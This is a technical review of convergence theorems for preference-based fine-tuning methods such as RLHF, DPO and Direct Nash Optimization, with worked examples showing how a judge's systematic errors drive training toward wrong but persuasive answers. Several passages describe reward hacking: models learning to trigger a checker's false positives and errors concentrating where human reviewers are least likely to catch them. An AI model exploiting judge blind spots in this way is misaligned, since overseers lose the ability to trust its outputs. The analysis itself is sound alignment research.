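# Convergence guarantees in AI alignment that assume an accurate judge

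## What a convergence guarantee says and where the judge enters

After its initial training on text, a large language model usually goes through a further stage in which it writes responses, a judge grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward the responses that earned good grades. The judge may be a person, a model that predicts people's preferences, a general-purpose AI model prompted to grade, or the same model that is in training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as their designers intend, have proved theorems for various procedures of this kind, showing that the model improves in every round, that it approaches a stated target, or that in a debate between two models the honest one can win.

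All these results have the form "if the judge has property P, the procedure reaches target T". In most cases the judge's own verdicts define T, so T is not simply "a better model". *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) aims for a model whose responses win against those of every rival, as judged by a learned preference model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can win, and defines the right answer as what a long procedure that consults human judgment would output.

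A convergence theorem can hold, with every condition met, while the trained model gets worse at the job its designers care about. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong, and the judge prefers the polished answer 60% of the time. The model starts by giving the correct answer 90% of the time. A common update in this literature multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the model's current output, then rescales. With a step size that multiplies the odds of the polished answer by about 2.7 per round, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 77%, 55%, 31%, 14% and then 6%. In every round the judge prefers the new model to the previous one, and after five rounds it prefers the model to its starting version 58% of the time. The process is converging, as the theorem guarantees, on a model that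 always gives the wrong answer. Researchers use the term over-optimization when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

### Policies, targets and rates

The theorems treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. They treat the judge as an oracle, a function that the algorithm can query and whose answers the proof takes as given. For example, *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an oracle that returns, for any prompt and any two responses, the probability that one beats the other. The paper later calls it unrealistic to expect exact values of this function in practice. A theorem about the oracle therefore applies to the judge used in practice only as far as the two agree.

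Many of the proofs also need a measure of how far one policy has moved from another, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from the first policy, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second policies assign to a response.

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. If a reference policy splits evenly between two answers and the trained one splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Training objectives commonly subtract a multiple of it from the judge's score, which keeps the model near its starting point. Rosset and colleagues describe this penalty as a way to limit over-optimization of a learned reward. The penalty slows the drift in the example above, but the judge still determines the direction of the drift.

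Monotonic improvement means that each round's policy is at least as good as the last, by a stated measure. Direct Nash Optimization has a guarantee of this kind, with the judge's preference as the measure. A convergence guarantee is a proof that repeated updates approach a stated target, often with a rate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) distinguishes linear rates, where the remaining distance shrinks like 0.9^T after T updates, from polynomial ones, where it shrinks like 1/T. After 50 updates, 0.9^T is about 0.005 and 1/T is 0.02.

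For procedures that learn from pairwise comparisons, the target is usually an equilibrium of a preference game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies, and because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy. Munos and colleagues give a case where finding the equilibrium differs from picking a single favorite response. Three equally large groups of people compare three responses, and each group has a firm view about only one pair. Overall, people prefer response 2 to response 1, response 3 to response 2, and response 1 to response 3, each two-thirds of the time. No response is best, and the equilibrium policy gives each of them a third of the time.

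The same case shows that a model can improve on its predecessor at every step without converging. A model that moved from response 1 to 2, then to 3, then back to 1 would beat its predecessor two times in three at each step and end up where it began.

Some proofs get around cycling by showing that a mixture of the past policies, which picks one at random for each prompt, approaches the equilibrium even though the individual policies may keep cycling. This is called average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is stronger because the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The difference matters in practice because running the mixture requires storing every past model. Rosset and colleagues, whose basic theorem guarantees average-iterate convergence, concede that nobody would realistically deploy the mixture. Zhou and colleagues compare eight algorithms, including their own,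 and four have last-iterate guarantees.

### Where the guarantees came from

Step-by-step improvement theorems came to this literature from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) asked whether any performance measure is sure to improve at every update. They worked with a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that gives each state and action a number between 0 and some maximum R. The reward function is given as part of the problem, so whether it is correct never comes up.

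An algorithm has to estimate how much reward a policy will collect in the long run. If it switches entirely to the actions that look best, an estimation error of ε can lower the policy's value by up to 2γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and an error of 0.01, the loss can be as large as 0.18.

Kakade and Langford's remedy was to mix a small share of the new policy into the old one. If the new policy's actions are better by A on average, over the states that the old policy visits, then a mixing share of (1−γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. For A = 0.2 and the same γ and R, the algorithm mixes in half a percent of the new policy and is guaranteed to gain at least 0.005. However, this gain is in value averaged over a distribution of starting states that the designer picks. Kakade and Langford point out that, within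 a restricted class of policies, the best one by that measure can do poorly from the states where the agent actually starts.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to general policies, replacing the mixing share with a penalty on KL divergence. Their proof assumes exact values for each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage, which would make the steps tiny, so they replaced the penalty with a cap on the average divergence. They report only that the resulting algorithm "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that Kakade and Langford's method still had no version that kept the per-step guarantee under function approximation, where a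 fitted function such as a neural network replaces a full table of values.

In this line of work, the reward is correct by definition, so all errors are about how much reward a policy will collect.

Games come close to that ideal. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero by having it play against itself, knowing only the rules. Each game ended with a score of −1, 0 or +1 under those rules, and the system adjusted its network to predict the scores better. It overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and then lost none of 100 games against it. This evidence was experimental and had no convergence theorem behind it, but the training had a property that would be useful in proving one. The network's mid-game estimates of who was winning could be badly wrong,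 but each finished game supplied a correct result to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit AlphaZero's success to the ease of checking who has won.

### What changes when the judge is a person or a model

A legal contract or a research plan has no final position that rules can score, as a game does, so the verdict is someone's opinion or a model's prediction of that opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own theorems. They note that human judgment is fallible and that reward models approximate it from a limited number of samples, so the oracle is likely to be flawed in the settings of interest.

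There is also usually nothing to check the judge's verdicts against, because people often want to use a fallible judge where they lack the true answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied how a judge's errors affect training, and it used decimal arithmetic because most of its measurements required the true answer.

Training also pushes the model toward responses that the judge gets wrong. The rules of chess return the right result however strong the players become, but a human reader has blind spots, and a process that rewards whatever the reader approves of will favor responses that fall into them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, a reviewer's error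 rate on ordinary work understates the error rate on work that a model has learned to get past review.

### Kinds of error

When the judge only accepts or rejects an answer, two numbers describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones has rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

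These rates don't show whether the errors repeat. Random errors are independent from query to query, so asking again averages them out. If a judge errs at random on 20% of queries, the majority verdict from asking the same question 25 times is right more than 99.9% of the time. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of input. A judge that is always wrong about the same 20% of questions is still wrong about all of them after 25 repetitions. Egashira and colleagues distinguish the two by what happens during training. Error rates stay constant under random noise but can change under systematic error, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

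That change comes from the induced distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the judge receives once models have trained against it, as opposed to the inputs it was tested on. A judge might reject every wrong answer except those containing a certain phrase. If 1 in 100 wrong answers contains the phrase before training and 95 in 100 do afterwards, the false-positive rate rises from 0.01 to 0.95 even though the judge has not changed. Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of shift deliberately. They built a checker that accepted wrong sums close enough to the true value, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of training.

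Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, found that almost all published error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. It also cites a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Four assumptions about the judge

The property P in "if the judge has property P" varies widely between papers. The list below gives the main versions, roughly from strong to weak.

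1. The judge is exact. Every query returns the correct value, and the same value each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest debate theorems use an oracle like this, a fixed function from questions to yes or no, and so does the idealized algorithm of Rosset and colleagues, whose oracle returns exact preference probabilities.

2. The judge is right up to independent noise. Each answer is a fresh random draw whose average is correct, so that enough queries reveal the truth. A judge who is right 70% of the time reaches about 92% by majority vote over 11 independent queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an oracle with independent random answers for their main theorem. Zhou and colleagues prove that noise in the updates leaves their algorithm's rate of convergence unchanged and adds a fixed error that grows with the variance of the noise. For the seven other algorithms in their comparison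 they found no stated result on noise.

3. The judge is better than chance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, require only that J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, be above zero. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. In their model of training, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero if J is positive, stays put if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers take over if J is negative. The model allows for a great many errors, provided that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct.

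4. The judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from a stated distribution. This version comes from *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The errors can be systematic and nobody needs to know where they lie, though a great deal then depends on which distribution the fraction refers to.

The order is only rough, because the last two assumptions tolerate different failures. A judge that flips 30% of its verdicts at random has J = 0.4, so training against it still works in Rad and colleagues' model, but it does not satisfy the fourth assumption for any small ε. A judge that is perfect on 99% of prompts and always wrong on the remaining 1% satisfies that assumption with ε = 0.01. On that 1%, it accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one, so J = −1. Because Rad and colleagues'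 equation applies to each prompt separately, training drives the model toward wrong answers on those prompts.

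## Direct Preference Optimization: guarantees that assume a model of human choice

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the judge preferred. Besides a low error rate, the DPO guarantees require a formula for how often the judge picks each response, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

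### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

The model gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden number r(x,y), its reward. The probability that the judge prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that each is preferred 50% of the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Because each response has a single reward, the model can't represent preferences that run in a circle, such as the combined preferences of the three groups of people in Munos and colleagues' example. Its best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is two-thirds.

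Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The first fits a reward function to the comparisons. The second trains the policy to maximize that reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref. DPO merges the stages, using the fact that the second one has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

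Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, and the two responses share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the probability of each recorded preference without any separate reward model. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data, where w is the response that the judge preferred and l is the other one:

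loss = −log σ( β log[ π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ] − β log[ π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ] )

In the earlier example, the judge prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer. If the starting model is correct 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is correct 13.5% of the time. That policy is still exactly optimal by the standard of these theorems, because they define the "true reward" as whatever explains the judge's choices.

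### What the theorems prove

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out how fast the reward estimate improves with more comparisons. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and that the labels follow Bradley–Terry. Under these assumptions, the error in the estimated weights shrinks like √(d/n) with n comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error.

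This result measures error only along the features in which the compared responses differ. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the data carry no information about how much the judge values length, and the bound doesn't cover errors in estimating that value.

Those uncovered mistakes matter once a policy chooses responses by their estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. Suppose, for example, that 999 of 1,000 comparisons pit response A against B, and only one involves C. If C wins that one by luck, the best-fitting reward for C is as high as the fitting procedure permits, and the policy switches to C.

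Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps every set of weights that is plausible given the data and judges each policy by the set that gives it the lowest score. The shortfall of the policy it chooses then also shrinks like √(d/n), multiplied by a coverage factor that is small when the comparisons include plenty of responses like those of the best policy. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They also connect the failure of the plain estimate to over-optimization, and regard penalties that keep a policy near its starting point as a practical form of pessimism.

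Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved what they describe as the first such bound for DPO itself. It applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, and it requires a starting model whose responses vary along every feature. To bring the shortfall below Δ, DPO needs roughly

n ≥ κ·d / (Δ²·β²·v²)

comparisons, where κ measures coverage. The term v is p(1−p) for the most lopsided preference p that the policy class allows. If no preference is far from even, v is about 0.25. If some run as high as 98 to 2, v is about 0.02, and the number of comparisons in the bound is roughly 160 times larger.

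Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can calculate the reward gap between two responses from how often the judge prefers one to the other. If a judge always picks A over B, the implied gap is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy pushes B's probability toward zero, whatever the value of β. The DPO theorems therefore don't cover an exact judge, which is the strongest assumption in most of this literature. They require a judge whose choices vary at the rate set by the logistic curve.

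### When the model cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so an update that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, even with unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, DPO finds only the closest approximation to the true reward that the policy class can express. Which approximation counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

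Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The judge correctly prefers the first, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the second response's probability. With β = 2, θ settles at about 0.5. The best response's probability falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88. If the same accurate judge had compared each pair equally often, θ would have moved in the other direction.

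Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which in their analysis can't lower the average reward. They propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds variables to the loss to make up for what the policy can't express. AuxDPO beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

### Labels flipped at random

The simplest way to add judge error to the theory is to suppose that each label comes out reversed with probability e, independently of everything else. If the judge's true preference for a response is p, the recorded preference is

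1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Flipping labels at any rate e below one half multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. This weakens preferences but doesn't reverse any of them, which is why this kind of noise does so little harm. The factor 1 − 2e also equals Rad and colleagues' J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) for a judge who flips accept-or-reject verdicts at rate e.

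Chowdhury and colleagues corrected the DPO loss for flips. Write L for the ordinary loss on a recorded pair, and L′ for the loss with the two responses swapped. Their corrected loss is

[ (1 − e)·L − e·L′ ] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. But dividing by 1 − 2e amplifies the remaining noise, so the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and the number of comparisons needed to keep the same bound grows by the square of that factor.

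| Flip rate e | Error bound multiplied by | Comparisons multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 |

They tested the correction by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88 and the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. This is strong evidence that the correction works when labels are flipped at random and at a known rate. Both conditions held here because the experimenters flipped the labels themselves.

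Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their theory. For practical use, they suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same judge, they contain the same errors.

A more basic problem is that no number of labels on a single pair can separate the judge's true preference from its errors. If the records show the judge preferring A to B 80% of the time, the judge may have a true preference of 80% and never slip, or a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 12.5%. Looking across many pairs helps a little, because a flip rate of 12.5% would keep every recorded preference below 87.5%, but only if the flip rate is the same for every pair. Agreement between human raters gives another hint, though raters who make the same mistake also agree. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language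 Models* (2024) also found DPO weak against flipped labels. Its remedy uses an adjustable parameter instead of a flip rate, and the paper acknowledges that this parameter may need tuning for each application.

Some recent work suggests that two-stage RLHF is more robust to corrupted labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers a setting where a share of the labels are effectively coin flips. When that share is 8%, it gives shortfalls on the order of 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF. The RLHF figure depends on the assumption that the class of reward models contains one extremely close to the true reward. It's hard to see why training would find that model. With unlimited labels on a single pair, a flexible reward model would reproduce the corrupted preference rate, just as DPO does.

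### Errors confined to a hidden class of prompts

The judge in the earlier example, who is right on 99% of prompts and always wrong on the other 1%, has an average flip rate of 0.01, so by the random-flip formula DPO should need about 4% more comparisons. But on the prompts the judge gets wrong, no number of comparisons helps.

In Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, the question is how long a learner must take to sort out errors of this kind. A fraction α of prompts are "hard", and the learner can't tell which. There are two possible worlds, and they differ only in which response is better on the hard prompts. On those prompts the judge leans slightly, choosing one response with probability 1/2 + b. On all the others, the judge's choices are coin flips. After n prompts, with at most one comparison on each, any learner must in at least one of the worlds expect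 to lose

(G/4) · exp( −n·α·k ), where k = 4b · atanh(2b)

G is the value a learner loses on the hard prompts by following the best policy for the wrong world. The function atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and k is close to 8b² when b is small.

With 1% hard prompts and a lean of 0.05, k is about 0.02, and the exponent reaches −1 only after about 5,000 comparisons, around 50 of them on hard prompts. Over those 50, the judge picks response A about 27.5 times on average in one world and 22.5 times in the other, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the counts only begin to distinguish the two worlds. At that point, the guaranteed loss has fallen from 0.25G to 0.09G.

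Gaikwad also gives an upper bound for a learner with an oracle that marks the hard prompts. This learner asks for comparisons only on marked prompts and goes with the majority. To get the expected loss down to η, it needs to draw about

ln(G/η) / (2αb²)

prompts. For a loss of a tenth of G, that comes to about 46,000 prompts, of which it sends only about 460 to the judge. So the oracle mainly saves on labels.

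Both calculations require the judge to behave differently in the two worlds, but under the paper's definitions it behaves the same in both. On a hard prompt, the better response is A in the first world and B in the second. The judge picks the better response 55% of the time in the first world and 45% of the time in the second, so it picks A 55% of the time in both. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, no number of comparisons can tell the worlds apart, and the upper bound fails. Marking the hard prompts wouldn't help, because the learner still wouldn't know whether the judge is right about them. The lower bound still holds, since the loss can only be larger than it requires, but the figure of 5,000 describes a milder case in which the judge weakly favors the better response in both worlds.

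A consistent bias in the wrong direction is therefore worse than the formula suggests. Correcting it requires information from outside the judge, such as verified answers to some of the hard prompts. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating human feedback as a channel that carries limited information. It derives a lower bound on the true error that stays the same as the dataset grows, provided the channel's capacity is fixed.

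### Re-running one AI judge

A recent variant of DPO shows how a proof can treat systematic error as if it were random. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced yes-or-no preferences with graded scores. For each of 450 mathematics problems, they generated eight solutions using different strategies. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, then scored every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. They proved that scores need fewer samples than binary comparisons by a factor that grows like K log K for K solutions per problem, or about 24 for eight. They also proved that DPO converges to the policy

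π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( U(x,y)/β )

where U is the utility of a solution. The proofs take U to be the true utility. In the experiments, U is the judge's score. They report a very close linear fit (R² = 0.97) between the reward that DPO learned and the "ground-truth utilities", but since those utilities are the judge's scores, the fit shows that DPO recovered the judge's opinion. The convergence proof also needs winners drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, whereas the paper's procedure for building pairs always names the higher-scoring solution as the winner. As with the exact judge above, the loss then has no finite minimum to converge to.

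An appendix models each score as the true utility plus an independent random error, and assumes that rerunning the judge with a new random seed gives an independent estimate. Under these assumptions, averaging enough runs gets arbitrarily close to the true utility. To measure the errors, Mohsin and colleagues had the judge re-score 200 solutions with five seeds each. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.087, from which they calculated that noise raises the number of samples needed by about 48%.

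Re-scoring measures how much the judge's scores vary around their own average. It doesn't measure how far that average is from the truth, and averaging the scores leaves any systematic error in place.

Repeating the judgment can even make the verdicts worse. Suppose a sound solution deserves a score of 0.60 and a slick one deserves 0.55, but the judge overrates the slick one by 0.10. At the measured noise level, a single run ranks the sound solution first about 34% of the time. Averaging 25 runs of each lowers that to about 2%, because it reduces the noise that sometimes offset the bias.

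Comparisons with the truth give better evidence about this judge. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with solution quality, which the team measured by correct answers on two of the datasets and expert ratings on the third. That is a good result for a small model, but the correlation was 0.88 for step-by-step solutions and only 0.71 for numerical ones. This difference suggests that the judge's errors depend on the kind of solution, contrary to the independence assumption.

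Four other AI judges ranked solutions much as Qwen did, and Mohsin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't reflect Qwen's own biases. The agreement is evidence against a bias peculiar to Qwen, but it can't rule out one that all five models share, for example from similar training data.

The method raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1, from 64.2% to 69.8% on held-out problems from the DeepMath dataset, and from 42.1% to 48.7% on HARDMath2. Researchers can check the answers to these problems, so the gains, rather than the convergence theorem, show that the judge was accurate enough to be useful there.

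## Direct Nash Optimization: a proof that every round improves

The DPO guarantees assume each response has a single reward, which rules out circular preferences. A group can have circular preferences even when each person in it is consistent. Munos and colleagues describe three people who rank three responses, from best to worst, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

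Fitting rewards to such a population can also make training too sensitive to small changes in its makeup. In the earlier example with three groups, suppose the group that prefers response 2 to response 1 shrinks from a third to 30%, and the other two grow to 35% each. The best-fitting reward is now slightly higher for response 1, so a policy that maximizes reward always gives response 1. If the same group instead grows slightly above a third, the policy always gives response 2.

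### The preference game

In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′|x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The win rate of policy π over policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is this probability averaged over prompts and responses from the two policies.

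In this notation, the equilibrium of the preference game is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

For the population with groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium policy gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A small change in the population therefore changes the policy only slightly.

Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to be more robust than a reward model to changes in the policy. When preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses appeared in the training data, whereas a perfectly fitted preference model would not. They add that real preference models are trained on limited data, so they are still more accurate where that data includes more comparisons.

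*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that papers in this line of work assume a preference oracle exists. The definition of the game does not require the oracle to be correct.

### The improvement inequality

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, trains a policy in rounds, each time to beat its current version. Write π_t for the policy in round t. In the exact form of the algorithm, the next policy π_{t+1} is the one that maximizes

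ℓ(π) = P(π ≻ π_t) − η · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the win rate over the current policy minus a penalty for moving away from it, with the KL divergence averaged over prompts. The solution has the same form as the one behind DPO, with a response's win rate against the current policy, r_t(x,y), in place of its reward:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( r_t(x,y)/η ) / Z(x)

The proof that the next policy is an improvement takes four steps.

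1. The current policy scores exactly 0.5, so ℓ(π_t) = 0.5. It wins half the time against itself, because P(y ≻ y′|x) and P(y′ ≻ y|x) sum to 1, and its divergence from itself is zero.

2. The next policy maximizes ℓ, so it scores at least as much as the current one: ℓ(π_{t+1}) ≥ 0.5.

3. Writing out the left-hand side gives P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) − η · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) ≥ 0.5.

4. Moving the penalty to the other side gives P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 0.5 + η · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

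KL divergence is never negative, so the next policy wins at least half the time, and more than half if it has changed at all. With η = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.12, it wins at least 56% of the time.

"Wins" here means that the oracle prefers the response or, as Rosset and colleagues put it, that it wins "with respect to the preference P". The proof's only assumption about the judge is that, for any pair of responses, the probabilities it gives each of beating the other sum to 1. A judge that always prefers the longer response meets this condition, so the theorem guarantees that each round's responses win on length. Some AI judges fail even this condition because they favor whichever response they read first. If a judge gives whichever of two equal responses comes first a 60% chance of winning, the two probabilities sum to 1.2.

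A trained network approximates the exact update. Rosset and colleagues bound the gap in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. With N training pairs, the bound on the expected square of this distance shrinks like 1/N. It is also proportional to a coverage factor, which is small if the data resemble the new policy's responses. An error of 0.03 in this distance can lower the win rate by at most 3 percentage points, so it would leave at least half of the 6-point gain in the example above. The bound assumes that the network can represent the exact update, an assumption of the kind that failed in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example.

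### A judge with one blind spot

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is correct, B is flawed, and C is wrong but persuasive. The starting policy gives them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. The judge correctly always prefers A to B, but it also always prefers C to both.

A's win rate against the starting policy is 0.70, because it beats B (0.45) and ties with itself (half of 0.50). The win rates of B and C are 0.225 and 0.975. With η = 0.5, the exact update multiplies each share by exp(2 × win rate), which is about 4.1 for A, 1.6 for B and 7.0 for C. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 gives 66%, 23% and 11%. The table shows three rounds of this update. Its last column gives the judge's accuracy on pairs of different answers from that round's policy, where the true order is A, then B, then C.

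| Round | A | B | C | Win rate over previous round, by the judge | Win rate over previous round, by true quality | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% | – | – | 83% |
| 1 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 62% | 56% | 60% |
| 2 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 61% | 48% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 3% | 46% | 62% | 40% | 6% |

The theorem holds in every round. The first round also improves true quality, because A gains more from B's decline than C does. After that, A stops gaining, C increasingly dominates, and each policy is worse than the one before. According to the judge, the final policy beats the starting one 81% of the time, but by true quality it wins only 40% of the time. After three more rounds, it would give C about 95% of the time as it approached an equilibrium of always giving C.

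The judge hasn't changed, and it would still be right 83% of the time on answers from the starting policy. Its accuracy falls to 6% on the induced distribution because training has nearly eliminated B, so the one comparison the judge gets right rarely comes up.

Rosset and colleagues suggest using validation data to choose the best round. In this example, labeling that data with the same judge would result in choosing round 3, even though round 1 is the best under correct labels.

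The true win rate equals the judge's win rate minus the average amount by which the judge overrates the new policy's answers against the old policy's. In round 1 the judge overrates them by 6 points, less than the 12-point gain it reports. In rounds 2 and 3 it overrates them by 13 and 22 points, more than the reported gains of 11 and 12. A theorem that guarantees true improvement would therefore have to limit the judge's error on pairs that include the new policy's answers, and nobody can measure that error directly until the new policy exists.

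### A theorem that includes the judge's error

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) includes judge error in the theorem for a related method. For each prompt, its algorithm draws a batch of responses from a base policy, queries the judge on every pair, and answers according to the equilibrium of the resulting game. This doesn't involve retraining the model.

They measure the result by its duality gap under people's true preferences. This is the highest win rate that any rival can achieve against the policy, minus the lowest win rate that the policy has against any rival. It is 0 at the true equilibrium and at most 1. With enough responses in the batch, they prove that

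duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C

Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's probabilities and the true ones on pairs of responses from the base policy. The coverage factor C equals 1 divided by the probability of the base policy's rarest response.

Because ε refers to the base policy, researchers could in principle estimate it before using the algorithm. The coverage factor C accounts for the possibility that the algorithm concentrates on exactly the responses the judge gets wrong. In the three-answer example, ε is about 0.31 and C is 20, so the bound is about 18, which is uninformative because the duality gap can't exceed 1. The judge's own equilibrium, which always gives answer C, has a duality gap of 1, the maximum. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 with the same coverage, ε would have to be below 0.0017. If each error is a complete reversal, that allows about three errors per million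 pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues also construct problems in which no method can improve on the product of ε and C by more than a constant factor. A rare response can therefore do a lot of damage if the judge greatly overrates it. If response C's starting share were 1% rather than 5%, the judge would make fewer errors on the base policy's pairs, but the bound would be more than twice as large.

### From the theorem to the DNO experiment

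Rosset and colleagues used a simplified algorithm in their experiments because they lacked exact preference probabilities. For each prompt, the current model writes five responses, and the teacher, a much stronger model called GPT-4-Turbo, writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo also judges the responses, reading all six in a single query and scoring each out of 6 for qualities such as relevance, correctness and conciseness.

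The judge gives each response one score, so its ranking of the six can't be cyclic. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the cyclic preferences that motivated the game.

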